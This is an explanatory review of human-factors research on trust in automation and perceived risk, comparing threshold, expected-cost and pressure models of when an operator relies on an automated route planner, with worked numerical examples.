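# Perceived Risk and the Need to Trust in Decisions to Rely on Automation

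## The decision to rely on automation and the pressures on it

Automation is technology that takes over part of a job a person would otherwise do, by gathering data, interpreting it, choosing a course of action or carrying one out. People who work with automation have to decide, often many times in a shift, how much of the job to leave to it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, have documented many cases in which people relied on automation that was failing or rejected automation that would have helped them.

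An operator is anyone who uses, supervises or takes advice from an automated system and can accept or override it to some degree. For example, an operator at a ground station might supervise several uncrewed aircraft. Each aircraft needs a route, which has to change when the weather or the mission changes. The operator can let a planning program draw up new routes and send them to the aircraft, or she can plan the routes herself.

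She relies on the planner when she lets it act or follows what it proposes. Compliance is the narrower term for acting on an alarm or a recommendation, as when the planner warns that two routes cross and she moves one. Her choice of whether to rely on the planner in a given situation is a trust decision. Trust is the attitude she brings to that choice, that the planner will help achieve the goal when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose.

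She has reasons not to rely on the planner. It might send an aircraft through icing cloud or closed airspace, and her estimate of how likely that is and how bad it would be is the perceived risk of relying. Planning by hand is also risky, because an aircraft burns fuel while it waits for a route and a hurried human planner makes slips. Her estimate of that danger is the perceived risk of not relying, which depends a good deal on her self-confidence, her belief that she can do the task without the automation.

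She also has reasons to go ahead. The mission imposes a task load, which is the amount and difficulty of the work. Her workload is the demand she experiences in meeting it, so a veteran and a novice with the same task load may report very different workloads. She and the planner are interdependent, meaning each depends on what the other does to get the work done. Her unit may also have told her to use the planner. The need to trust is the external pressure to rely on automation that arises from interdependence, task demands and organisational requirements.

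### Attitude, intention and act

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean what the operator thinks of the planner, what she is willing to do, or what she does. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, separate these using a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude helps to form an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will further one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable.

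Trust is based on three kinds of beliefs about the automation. Beliefs about performance concern what it does, for example that the planner's routes have been sound all month. Beliefs about process concern how it works, such as how the planner weighs fuel against distance. Beliefs about purpose concern why its designers built it. A new operator may have little information beyond a written description of the purpose. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which such a description was enough to give people high initial trust.

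An operator's intention to rely on automation depends on her trust in it, her workload, the perceived risk, her self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation. Even when she intends to rely on it, circumstances may prevent her. An operator who trusts an automated planner and intends to use it will still plan by hand if she does not have time to set it up. An observer therefore cannot infer her trust directly from her behaviour.

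Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This willingness follows from an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, and it does not depend on being able to monitor or control that party. A person takes on risk only by acting on the willingness, which they call "risk taking in relationship".

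In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) identify these as the two definitions that researchers on trust in AI cite most, and argue that they are compatible because the attitude guides the willingness. That is fair, but the choice of definition matters when people are pressured to rely on automation. Suppose the unit orders everyone to use the planner, and an operator who thinks poorly of it becomes willing to go along. The attitude definition separates her opinion of the planner from the effect of the order, so her trust has not changed. Under the willingness definition, it is much harder to tell whether the order has raised her trust or only her readiness to obey.

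A definition of trust written for people may not apply to machines. Mayer and colleagues restrict theirs to trust in a party that seems to act with a will of its own. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, though it embodies those of its designers. They describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some participants could delegate to an automatic controller. Others believed they could delegate to another operator, but this was the same controller. Trust was more strongly linked to the decision to delegate when people knew they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that they felt the final responsibility was theirs alone, whereas they could share it with a human partner.

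### Misuse and disuse

The usual names for the two errors in this decision, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

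Both errors are linked to calibration, the match between the operator's trust and what the automation can do. Misuse is more likely when the operator trusts the planner more than its abilities warrant, and disuse when she trusts it less. Her trust also has to match the planner's abilities in each setting, not just on average. If the planner is good over open country and poor near airports, an operator who trusts it moderately everywhere will trust it too little over open country and too much near airports. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks functional specificity.

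Good calibration does not guarantee a good decision. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that a person can judge a system accurately and still rely on it when she should not, because she underrates how well she would do without it. Whether reliance counts as misuse therefore depends on both the system and the alternative to using it.

### The conditions under which trust matters

Adams (2005), in *Trust vs. Confidence*, a short theoretical paper for Canada's defence research agency, argues that trust becomes an issue only where there is risk, vulnerability, uncertainty and interdependence. She credits the list to Mayer and colleagues and uses it to distinguish trust from confidence, by which she means a judgement about how probable a specific event is. Estimating from a person's record whether he will be on time for a meeting takes only confidence if you lose nothing by being wrong. If he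 is a friend who has arranged to meet you, trust becomes an issue because your afternoon depends on him. Similarly, an off-duty operator who guesses how many of the planner's routes will fail this week is making a confidence judgement, but she has to decide whether to trust the planner when her own aircraft is in the air.

All four conditions hold for the operator at the ground station, and each gives her a reason for caution and a reason to rely on the planner. She could lose an aircraft to a bad route or a late one, so risk is a reason both for caution and for relying on the planner. She is vulnerable to the planner's mistakes if she relies on it and to the effects of her own overload if she does not. She is uncertain about the routes because she has no time to check them all, which is also largely why she needs the planner. Interdependence exposes her to the planner's errors, but it exists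 because she cannot do the whole job alone.

Her caution and her need for the planner both depend on these conditions. If the routes made no difference to anyone, she would have no reason to fear the planner or to want it. Mayer and colleagues make part of this point when they write that the need for trust arises only in a risky situation. Caution and need are therefore hard to study separately, because a harder or more dangerous mission will often increase both at once.

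Adams says when trust matters, but not how an operator weighs the reasons against each other. She cites a 2003 review of trust in automated systems, which she wrote with Bruyn and Houde for Canada's defence department, but for the narrower point that it makes sense to speak of trusting a machine at all. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a paper on autonomous space systems, addresses the balance more directly, saying that trust relies on a gain, to the person's goals or to the mission, that justifies taking a risk. It does not specify how large the gain has to be, and most of the disagreement is about that.

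### Where the need to trust comes from

Of these sources, interdependence is the one most built into the design of the job. The automated planner tracks every aircraft's position and can keep them apart. The operator knows that searching for a missing walker matters more today than surveying power lines. Routes planned without her knowledge would serve the wrong purpose, and aircraft might collide if she planned the routes without the planner's calculations.

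Task demands put a different kind of pressure on the decision to rely on automation. For example, a storm moves in and all the aircraft need new routes at once, while one of them is following a vehicle that the operator must keep in view. She could plan any one of the routes herself, but not all of them in time.

An organisation may have a written procedure that requires the operator to use the planning program. It may also create the requirement without an order, by staffing the station with one person on the assumption that the program will do the planning. Parasuraman and Riley call it "abuse" when designers automate functions and managers install the result without proper regard for human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do, which they say can encourage both misuse and disuse.

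The three sources combine in practice. For example, the staffing decision made the storm unmanageable. But the sources change at very different speeds. An order lasts until somebody withdraws it, task demands can rise and fall within minutes, and interdependence usually lasts until somebody redesigns the work.

No accepted scale combines the three sources of the need to trust into one measure, and authors use different names for the parts. Mayer and colleagues use the term "need for trust", and Adams uses "need for interdependency". In Lee and See's model, workload and the effort of engaging the automation help to form the intention to rely, time limits act later, and the organisation appears mainly as an influence on how trust develops. *Trust motivation*, a paper in organisational psychology, uses its title phrase for the self-regulatory processes that underlie trust decisions. This concept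 overlaps with the need to trust but concerns the person more than the situation. Even the better-known components are hard to measure. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, observe that human–robot interaction research and game theory have both struggled to measure risk, vulnerability and the expectations that go with trust.

"Perceived risk" causes the most confusion, because researchers use it for risks that have opposite effects on reliance. Mayer and colleagues mean the risk of the trusting act, so more of it discourages reliance. Wisniewski and colleagues mean the risk a person faces without the AI's help, which is a reason to rely on it. In their example, an accident has blocked the motorway, and the risk is what happens to a driver who ignores the navigation system and stays on the same route. A finding that perceived risk raises or lowers reliance is therefore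 hard to interpret without knowing which risk the researchers meant.

### Four views of the decision

There are four main views of how trust and perceived risk bear on the decision to rely on automation. On the threshold view, which comes from Mayer and colleagues, the operator relies on the automation when her trust exceeds the perceived risk. On the expected-cost view, she compares what she could lose by relying with what she could lose by not relying. On the interdependence view, which starts from the structure of the joint work, the need to trust comes from the ways the operator and the planner depend on each other. On the pressure view, workload, orders or the lack of an alternative can lead the operator to rely on automation she trusts little or not at all.

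Each view may suit some situations, but they disagree on several points that evidence could settle. One is whether the danger of not relying affects the decision. The expected-cost view treats it the same way as the danger of relying, while the threshold view in its simplest form compares trust only with the danger of relying. Another is what the need to trust changes. It might raise the operator's trust, lower the trust she requires before she will rely, or change her behaviour without changing her opinion of the planner. This affects what a researcher may conclude from seeing her rely, since on the threshold view she must have trusted the planner enough, while on the pressure view she need not have trusted it at all.

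The two views also make different predictions when the stakes go up. If flying becomes more dangerous and her trust stays the same, the threshold view predicts that she will take back some of the planning. The expected-cost view predicts this only if the added danger comes mostly from the planner's mistakes; if it comes from delay, she should rely on the planner more. If she is under an order she cannot refuse, she may keep using the planner as before.

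## Weighing trust against perceived risk

Suppose the operator lets the planner route an aircraft on a routine photographic survey in the morning, but refuses to let it route the same aircraft in the afternoon, when it is carrying blood to a hospital. Her opinion of the planner has not changed. The threshold view explains the difference with the single comparison that Mayer and colleagues propose. She relies on the planner when her trust, T, is greater than the risk she perceives in the situation, R. Carrying blood raises R above T, so she plans the route herself.

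### The case for a threshold

Trust comes in degrees, but the choice to rely on automation is often yes or no and can differ from one task to the next. In a threshold model, a person relies on automation when their trust exceeds a certain level. That level can differ between people, so two people who report the same trust may behave differently even if both report it accurately.

The view has the merit of being simple enough to test. Mayer and colleagues give no units for trust or risk, so nobody can calculate in advance where the threshold lies, but two predictions follow whatever the units. If perceived risk stays the same, more trust should never make an operator abandon the planner, and if trust stays the same, more perceived risk should never make her start using it.

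Mayer and colleagues limit perceived risk (R) to a person's beliefs about likely gains and losses, excluding considerations that involve the party she might trust. They criticize earlier work on risk for combining the two. If the operator included the planner's errors in both T and R, she would count the same doubt twice. The planner's record therefore belongs in T, while the value of the cargo and the weather belong in R.

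Some automation researchers use the comparison almost unchanged. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to measuring trust, people rely on automation when their trust outweighs the situational risk. Survey results are consistent with this. In *Clinicians' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, perceived risk had no significant effect on trust in AI but was associated with less AI-driven decision making, as one would expect if risk affects whether trust leads to reliance. *Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a master's thesis in which 192 people responded to written scenarios, also links some kinds of perceived situational risk to less reliance. However, both results come from questionnaires, and a proper test would have to vary what people stand to lose.

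### Other attitudes, and obstacles to acting on them

Lee and See give perceived risk no special standing among the attitudes that combine with trust to form an intention. They also note that operators sometimes knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how the automation behaves, a motive that a threshold would not capture. An operator doing this might rely on a route planner she does not yet trust.

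There is good evidence that self-confidence affects reliance on automation. Lee and See cite experiments by Lee and Moray in which operators tended to favour manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. They also cite a study by Kantowitz and colleagues in which a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The threshold T > R does not directly predict this difference because it does not include the drivers' own ability. But trust also fell further in the familiar city, which may explain some of the effect.

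A lack of time, or a planner set to the wrong mode, can also keep an operator from relying on the automation when she intends to. An observer who applies the threshold rule would then infer that her trust (T) is below her perceived risk (R).

Lee and See also doubt that people make the comparison consciously. Experts seldom consider all their alternatives, and emotion influences choices before reasoning does. In a gambling experiment by Bechara and colleagues, healthy participants began to show a skin response ahead of risky choices, and to avoid those choices, before they explicitly recognised the risk. The threshold view is compatible with this if it describes only which choices people make, not how they make them. A harder problem is that dread about a storm might also affect the operator's view of the planner, in which case T and R would not vary independently.

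### Situational and relational risk

Mayer and colleagues define R to exclude doubts about the trusted party, but an operator asked "how risky is this?" may include them. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) therefore separate two kinds of perceived risk. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Missing Pieces* that situational risk is inherent in the setting of the decision, while relational risk comes from the AI. They studied gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliveries in their own vehicles. These drivers face situational risk because their earnings vary with demand whatever they do. If they follow a tool that forecasts earnings from past data, they also face relational risk, because the forecast may be wrong.

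Stuck and colleagues conclude from the few studies available that perceived situational risk affects whether people act on their trust, while perceived relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust itself. This fits the threshold view well, because situational risk corresponds to R and relational risk is already part of T. The strong relationship between relational risk and trust is less informative than it seems, though, because asking someone whether the planner is likely to let her down is close to asking whether she trusts it. Their model also includes a person's general readiness to take risks, so two operators with the same trust and the same view of the danger may still choose differently.

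Solberg and colleagues (2022) consider a wider range of risks. *Trust in AI*, a summary by IFE, the Norwegian institute behind their model of trust, perceived risk and reliance, lists risks that may put people off an AI decision aid. Using the aid might expose sensitive information or leave an organisation open to sabotage. The user might also lose her job, her skills or the tasks she finds meaningful. Some of these risks grow as the system improves. A planner that never makes a mistake threatens the operator's job more than a mediocre one does, so she may be reluctant to rely on it even if she has no doubts about its abilities. This case does not fit neatly into the division between situational and relational risk, because the threat comes from the planner but does not depend on its failing.

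Chen and colleagues used this model to design their study. In their account, people have a baseline level of trust, and the risk they perceive in the situation determines how far they act on it. The results of relying on the system can then change either their opinion of it or their perception of the situation. If the planner brings an aircraft safely through a storm, the operator may think better of the planner, or she may decide that storms are less dangerous than she had thought. Either conclusion would make her more willing to rely on the planner next time, but only the first is an increase in trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* excludes the second, because it treats situational risk as unaffected by feedback.

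The study gave 51 drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated what they would earn. Chen and colleagues presented the estimates in four ways and surveyed the drivers over seven days of use. More finely divided estimates and hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. This is roughly what one would expect if the way uncertainty is presented can shift the threshold for relying on the tool without changing trust. However, the measure of reliance was crude. Drivers counted as not relying on the tool if they wanted to reduce or pause their use of it, or if they failed to complete the next day's survey, and only 33 of the 51 finished the trial. Some of the recorded reliance may therefore reflect drivers' willingness to keep answering surveys.

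### Risk as the outlook without the machine

Wisniewski and colleagues start from Mayer and colleagues' definition of risk, which concerns gains and losses that do not involve the trusted party. They argue that when the trusted party is an AI, these are the gains and losses a person faces without its help. Perceived risk then becomes how she expects to fare if she does the job without the AI, and it includes all of Lee and See's attitudes other than trust, such as workload and self-confidence. What Lee and See call trust becomes "perceived trustworthiness", which is how she expects to fare if she uses the AI.

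Each outlook is a probability distribution over outcomes. The person's goal determines which outcomes count and how good or bad they are, and the situation determines how likely each one is. For a commuter who wants to reach work on time, the outcomes range from arriving early to arriving late. The distribution she perceives for each option may differ from the actual one. She weighs the two perceived outlooks and forms an intention to use the system or not.

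The rule can still be written T > R, but R now stands for how good the operator's prospects seem without the machine, which reverses the effect of danger. Suppose a storm makes planning by hand hopeless. On the usual reading, the storm increases the perceived risk, which raises R and discourages the operator from relying on the automated planner. On Wisniewski and colleagues' reading, the storm worsens her prospects without the planner, which lowers R and encourages her to rely on it.

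Mayer and colleagues' text gives each reading some support. They describe perceived risk as the situational factors that "necessitate trust", which sounds like a reason to rely. But they also write of the perceived risk "of the trusting behavior" and say that a person will not act when this risk exceeds her trust. Their example is a supervisor who might hand an important account to an employee and face the repercussions if he mishandles it. They do not consider what would happen if the supervisor kept the account. Wisniewski and colleagues have therefore corrected the model more than interpreted it.

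A researcher needs to ask the operator what she expects to happen if she uses the planner and, separately, what she expects if she does not. A questionnaire that asks only how risky the situation is cannot show which of these risks she had in mind.

### Whether a threshold leaves room for need

The formula T > R has no term for the consequences of refusing to use the automation. Suppose a storm has closed half the sector, eight aircraft need new routes, and the operator thinks the automated planner is mediocre. Her trust is low and the danger is high, so T > R fails and the threshold view predicts that she will plan by hand, even though she cannot plan eight routes that way in time.

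Mayer and colleagues offer part of an answer. They count possible gains as well as losses among the stakes, and say that the chance of a good outcome changes the overall risk. They also list the available alternatives among the circumstances that affect what trust leads to. An operator with no good alternative might therefore see more to gain from relying on the automation, and her R might fall. But they do not explain how alternatives enter the comparison between trust and perceived risk. When a lack of alternatives leads someone to cooperate with a party she does not trust, they class it as cooperation without trust, which their model does not cover.

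Lee and See can answer that need enters when the operator forms her intention. Her workload is overwhelming and she has no confidence that she can manage alone, so she intends to rely on the planner even though her opinion of it hasn't improved. However, their diagram of the process assigns no weights to these influences. The storm increases her workload, which encourages her to rely on the planner, but it also increases the perceived risk, which may discourage her, and leaves her less time to set the planner up. Their account is consistent with whatever she does, so it helps researchers decide what to measure but is a poor guide to what they will find.

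Wisniewski and colleagues have the neatest answer. In their model, a person needs the machine when she expects to do badly without it. If she would otherwise have eight late routes, she relies on a planner she thinks is mediocre, because eight mediocre routes are better than eight late ones. The model accounts for this without a separate term for need.

One drawback of Wisniewski and colleagues' answer is that it makes the decision a direct comparison between two options, so R is no longer a level of danger that trust has to overcome. Another is that workload has two roles. They include it in perceived risk, where it is a reason to use the system, but they also name it as an outside factor that can prevent a person from using a system she intends to use. An overloaded operator may well want the planner more and have less time to start it. A researcher who measures only her workload and her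 behaviour cannot separate the two effects.

It is also hard to say what counts as a loss. If the operator's goal is to have safe routes on time, neither the exhaustion of planning them by hand nor a reprimand for ignoring an order to use the planner belongs among the outcomes. The model can include both only if her goal is widened to cover her own comfort and her standing with her employer. But if the goal is wide enough, almost any decision will look like a sensible comparison of outlooks.

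### Two standards for a good decision

These disagreements also affect how researchers judge a decision to rely. One standard applies to the operator's attitude and requires her trust to match what the automation can do, which is called calibration. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. An operator who trusts an excellent planner only slightly more than a poor one has poor resolution. They also want trust to have temporal specificity, meaning that it should keep up with changes in capability, such as when a planner gets worse after losing its weather data. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, states the hope behind this standard, that correctly calibrated trust should lead to appropriate reliance.

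Wisniewski and colleagues think the standard is incomplete. In their view, people decide appropriately if they rely on automation when the actual outlooks favour it and decline when they do not. They illustrate the difference with a driver on her usual motorway commute who has left plenty of time. An outdated navigation system suggests local roads, which may have filled up by the time she reaches them. She should stay on the motorway, where she will most likely be slightly early, because on the local roads she may be early or late, with early only a little more likely.

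She can make the wrong choice even when her trust in the navigation system is perfectly calibrated. In an invented example, the motorway gives her a 95% chance of arriving 5 minutes early and a 5% chance of arriving 30 minutes late, for an average of about 3 minutes early. The local roads give her a 55% chance of arriving 3 minutes early and a 45% chance of arriving 15 minutes late, for an average of about 5 minutes late. Her trust is calibrated because she knows the figures for the local roads exactly. But she has little confidence in her own judgement of traffic and expects to be 10 minutes late on the motorway, so she follows the system onto the local roads.

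Wisniewski and colleagues say that a person can also make the same mistake by judging both options accurately but weighing them differently out of risk aversion. In the invented case, a driver who cares only about the worst possible outcome will take the local roads, because being 15 minutes late is better than being 30 minutes late. It is less clear that this is a mistake. If her employer forgives 15 minutes but sacks people for 30, she may be right. Wisniewski and colleagues can reply that being sacked is one of the consequences to be weighed, since how bad an outcome is depends on the person's goal. That is reasonable, but then nobody can call a decision inappropriate without first settling what the person wanted and how she ought to weigh a small chance of disaster against a large chance of inconvenience. In their own example, they compare the most likely outcomes, which is only one of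 several possible rules.

Lee and See are closer to this position than the criticism suggests. They accept that the demands of setting up automation can make reliance inappropriate even when trust is high and the automation is very capable. They present good calibration as a way to reduce misuse and disuse, but not necessarily eliminate them. Calibration still has a practical advantage as a design target, because a designer can often improve what the operator knows about the planner but can do little about how well she plans by hand.

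Many experiments on AI advice use a different standard from either of these. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten of them counted accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. This method cannot distinguish a person who recognised good advice from one who happened to agree with it. Another ten avoided this problem with measures from Schemmer and colleagues, which require recording each person's own answer before they see the advice. The studies then calculated how often people gave up a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong. The other two studies examined whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision.

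Scoring decisions by whether the advice turned out to be correct can count the better choice as an error. Suppose the planner is right 98 times in 100, the operator working by hand is right 80 times, and she cannot tell which two of the planner's routes are bad. Her best policy is to accept them all. Every acceptance is appropriate by Wisniewski and colleagues' standard, but scoring by outcome counts two of them as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis hold that a person who follows everything an accurate system suggests is complying, so her reliance is not appropriate even if her performance improves. Lee and See allow that relying on imperfect automation may be right even though some outcomes will be wrong.

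Lee and See have the stronger argument when an operator has no time to check the routes, because the scoring method penalizes her for lacking information she could not get. If checking is quick and easy, it is fair to criticize her for the two bad routes.

Both standards also apply to one decision-maker at a time. *Trusting Automation*, a review of more recent research, objects that work on calibration neglects system-wide results, such as resilience. If every operator at the station correctly judges that the planner is a little better than she is, and so always uses it, they may all be out of practice when it fails.

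## Comparing the expected costs of relying and not relying

On the expected-cost view, an operator's need for the planner is the cost of working without it, in mistakes and effort. Her trust is her estimate of how rarely the planner will fail, so trust and need both belong in one comparison.

The idea is close to Wisniewski and colleagues' comparison of a person's prospects with and without the machine, with the added requirement that the operator weigh the possible outcomes by comparing their average in each case.

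### The highest error rate worth accepting

An expected cost is what a choice would cost on average if the operator made it many times. Let p be the probability that the planner gets a route wrong, A the loss when it does, and c the cost of using it, such as the time to set it up and check its output. Let q be the probability that the operator gets a route wrong by hand, M the loss when she does, and e the effort of planning by hand. She should rely on the planner when

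pA + c < qM + e

Subtracting c from both sides and dividing by A gives the condition on the planner's error rate:

p < (qM + e − c) / A

The right-hand side is the break-even rate, the highest planner error rate at which relying is still worthwhile. It goes up when the operator makes more mistakes, when her mistakes do more harm or when planning by hand takes more effort. It goes down when the planner's mistakes do more harm or when the planner takes more effort to use. If the cost of setting up the planner exceeds the total expected cost of working by hand, the break-even rate is negative, and even a planner that makes no mistakes isn't worth using.

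A storm that makes planning by hand harder raises the break-even error rate but does not change p. When the operator needs the planner more, she can therefore rely on it with less trust, even though her opinion of it has not improved. An observer who sees her rely on it can conclude only that she thinks its error rate is below the break-even rate, which may be very high.

### The aircraft case

Suppose the planner gets 4% of routes wrong. The operator gets 2% wrong when she manages few aircraft and 10% wrong when she manages many. A manual error costs 100 units, the effort of planning a route by hand costs 1, and using the planner costs nothing extra.

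| Situation | Cost by hand | Cost with planner | Break-even error rate | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load, planner error costs 100 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 | 3% | By hand |
| High load, planner error costs 100 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 4 | 11% | Planner |
| High load, planner error costs 300 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 12 | 3.7% | By hand |
| High load, planner error costs 300, penalty of 2 for working by hand | 10 + 1 + 2 = 13 | 12 | 4.3% | Planner |

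The planner is equally good in all four rows. When its errors do as much harm as the operator's, whether she should rely on it depends on her workload, because she makes five times as many mistakes when she is busy. She would be following the rule if she used the planner in the storm and refused it on a quiet morning, even though her trust in it had not changed.

An error by the planner might cost three times as much as an error by hand if, for example, she would notice her own slip sooner. If each planner error costs 300, planning by hand has a slightly lower expected cost even under high load. Under high load, the planner is worth using only if its errors cost less than 275 each, since 4% of 275 is 11.

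The penalty in the last row might be a reprimand from a manager who wants everyone to use the planner. With the penalty included, relying has the lower expected cost for the operator, at 12 against 13. But expected accident losses alone are still 12 with the planner and 10 by hand, so her sensible choice increases the expected damage to aircraft. Which option the rule favours therefore depends on whose costs are counted. Organisations do penalise people for not using automation, and even a small penalty can change which option is better for the operator when the expected costs are this close.

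Effort can have the same effect as a penalty. If a tired operator felt that each route took 3 units of effort instead of 1, the expected cost of planning by hand would again be 13, and she would choose the planner. Unlike a reprimand, though, her exhaustion is a real cost rather than one her employer has chosen to create.

The rule also predicts more exactly how the choice changes as the stakes rise. Suppose an error causes the same loss, L, whether the operator or the planner makes it. The operator should then rely on the planner when (p − q)L < e − c. If the planner makes fewer mistakes than she does and is no more trouble to use, this holds however large L becomes, so higher stakes give her no reason to take back control. If the planner makes more mistakes and she uses it only to save effort, a large enough L will reverse her choice. For example, suppose the error rates are 4% for the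 planner and 3% for her, manual control takes effort of 2, and using the planner takes none. Relying then has the lower expected cost when L is 100 (4 against 5) and the higher when L is 300 (12 against 11).

### Trust as a bet

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a paper from the early 1980s, argued that deciding to trust a person is like deciding whether to place a bet. The person who trusts knows, more or less, what she could lose (L), what she could gain (G) and the probability (P) that the other party is trustworthy. If she neither likes nor dislikes risk, she should trust when

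P / (1 − P) > L / G

The odds of success must be better than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. Coleman's main example is a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London bank Hambros late on a Friday and asked for £200,000 within half an hour, because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his vessel without cash. The manager arranged the loan within minutes, with no contract. If the manager had expected the shipowner's future business to be worth £10,000 (an invented figure), he would have needed odds better than 20 to 1, or a probability of repayment above about 95%.

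Coleman's bet and the expected-cost rule make the same comparison. G and L measure how much better or worse off a person is than if she had not trusted, so for the operator they depend on the cost of planning by hand, which is 11 under high load. When the planner gets a route right, she is 11 better off. When it makes an error costing 100, she is 89 worse off. Relying on the planner is therefore worthwhile if the odds that it is right are better than 89 to 11, or about 8 to 1. A planner that is right 96% of the time has odds of 24 to 1, which is enough. If its errors cost 300, the required odds rise to about 26 to 1, and 24 to 1 is slightly too low. Coleman's formula includes need implicitly, because a worse alternative increases G and reduces L.

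Coleman observes that people know some of these quantities better than others. The bank knew exactly what it could lose, had a vaguer idea of what it could gain, and knew least about whether the shipowner would pay. He concludes that a person deciding whether to trust will look for information that moves her estimate of P well above or below the critical point. An operator with a spare hour might test the planner on old missions for the same reason.

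Coleman set out his account of trust in *Foundations of social theory* (1990), and economists have since tested whether people behave as the bet implies. Bolle and Kaehler (2006), in *Coleman's Hypothesis on trusting behaviour and a remark on meta-studies*, reasoned that if people judge others' trustworthiness correctly on average, they should trust more often when trusting is more profitable on average. A meta-study of existing trust experiments did not confirm this prediction, but their own experiment, which used a wider range of payoffs, supported it. People may respond to costs and gains mainly when these differ a lot. If so, a comparison as close as 11 against 12 would predict very little about their behaviour.

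*On the economics and biology of trust* starts from Coleman's definition and argues that beliefs about other people's trustworthiness, together with attitudes to risk, do not fully explain why people trust. The evidence comes from behavioural, genetic and neurobiological studies of trust between people. Some of what the bet leaves out may be how people feel about being let down by another person, and how much of that applies to a route planner is an open question.

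### Jobs that are too important to get wrong, or to leave undone

In 1994 the computer scientist Stephen Marsh proposed a formula for artificial agents that have to decide whether to cooperate. The agent first works out its situational trust, by multiplying its general trust in the partner by the utility it expects from the job and by the job's importance. It then works out a cooperation threshold:

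threshold = importance × perceived risk / (perceived competence + general trust)

An agent cooperates if its situational trust is above a threshold. The textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations* explains this as comparing how much trust you have in a situation with how much you need.

In Marsh's example, two agents each have a piece of furniture too heavy to move alone. In one case, an agent has general trust of 0.63 in its partner, expects utility of 0.8 and rates the job's importance at 0.5, so its situational trust is about 0.25. With perceived risk of 0.4 and competence of 0.7, the threshold for cooperating is about 0.15, so the agent cooperates. In a second case, both agents are under strict orders to move the furniture. Importance rises to 0.85, but general trust is only 0.25. Situational trust is 0.17, below the threshold of 0.24, so the agent refuses to cooperate despite its orders.

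The formula cannot represent need very well, because importance multiplies both sides and cancels out. However important the job is, the agent cooperates when utility × general trust × (competence + general trust) is greater than perceived risk. Marsh says that orders and reprimands should also affect the utility and the risk, but he leaves utility at 0.8 in this example.

Marsh did see that an agent might demand more trust because a job is too important to do badly, or less because it is too important to leave undone. For the second case he offers another version of the threshold, which divides by importance, but he mostly uses the first version. The expected-cost rule covers both cases without a second version. A, the loss when the planner errs, is large if the job is too important to do badly, and the cost on the manual side is large if it is too important to leave undone. If the operator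 can't finish by hand at all, q is 100% and M is the loss from having no route.

Marsh suggests that an agent that must cooperate without enough trust use a "safety net", such as watching the partner's progress or moving the furniture a little at a time. The operator could likewise release the planner's routes one at a time, checking each before releasing the next. That would reduce A, since she would catch some errors early, but it would raise c.

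### Misses and false alarms

A single error rate is too crude for automation that watches for trouble, because it can fail by missing a real problem or by raising a false alarm. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should do such a job. It requires the miss and false-alarm probabilities of each, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how often failures occur in the first place. If only errors carry a cost, one can write the expected cost of either as

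f × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − f) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

where f is the probability of a failure at any given check. The job should go to whichever has the lower total.

Suppose an engine monitor misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of checks when nothing is wrong. An operator watching the same gauges misses 20% and raises a false alarm on 1%. A miss costs 10,000 and a false alarm costs 10. If 1 check in 1,000 involves a failure, the expected cost over 1,000 checks is about 600 for the monitor and 2,100 for the operator. If only 1 check in 10,000 involves a failure, the expected cost over 1,000 checks is about 510 for the monitor and 300 for the operator, so relying on the operator becomes the better choice even though neither's error rates have changed.

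In the first case, the operator should respond to every alarm, even though about 50 of every 51 are false. Responding costs 10, and a 1-in-51 chance of preventing a loss of 10,000 is worth nearly 200. This is hard to learn from experience, and she might well come to think the monitor useless, because almost every response will seem to have been wasted.

Misses and false alarms often have very different consequences. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives the example of a driverless train, which may kill someone if it misses a person on the track but may only run late if it brakes for an object. The paper also notes that false alarms have often damaged people's performance and trust in automation more than misses have. If trust falls most after the less serious kind of error, an operator may reject a system whose mistakes are mostly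 harmless. The paper also cites a fault-detection study by Müller and colleagues in which an AI sometimes missed a fault and highlighted a sound area at the same time. This combination did more harm than a miss and a false alarm separately, so adding up the harm from each kind of error may understate the total.

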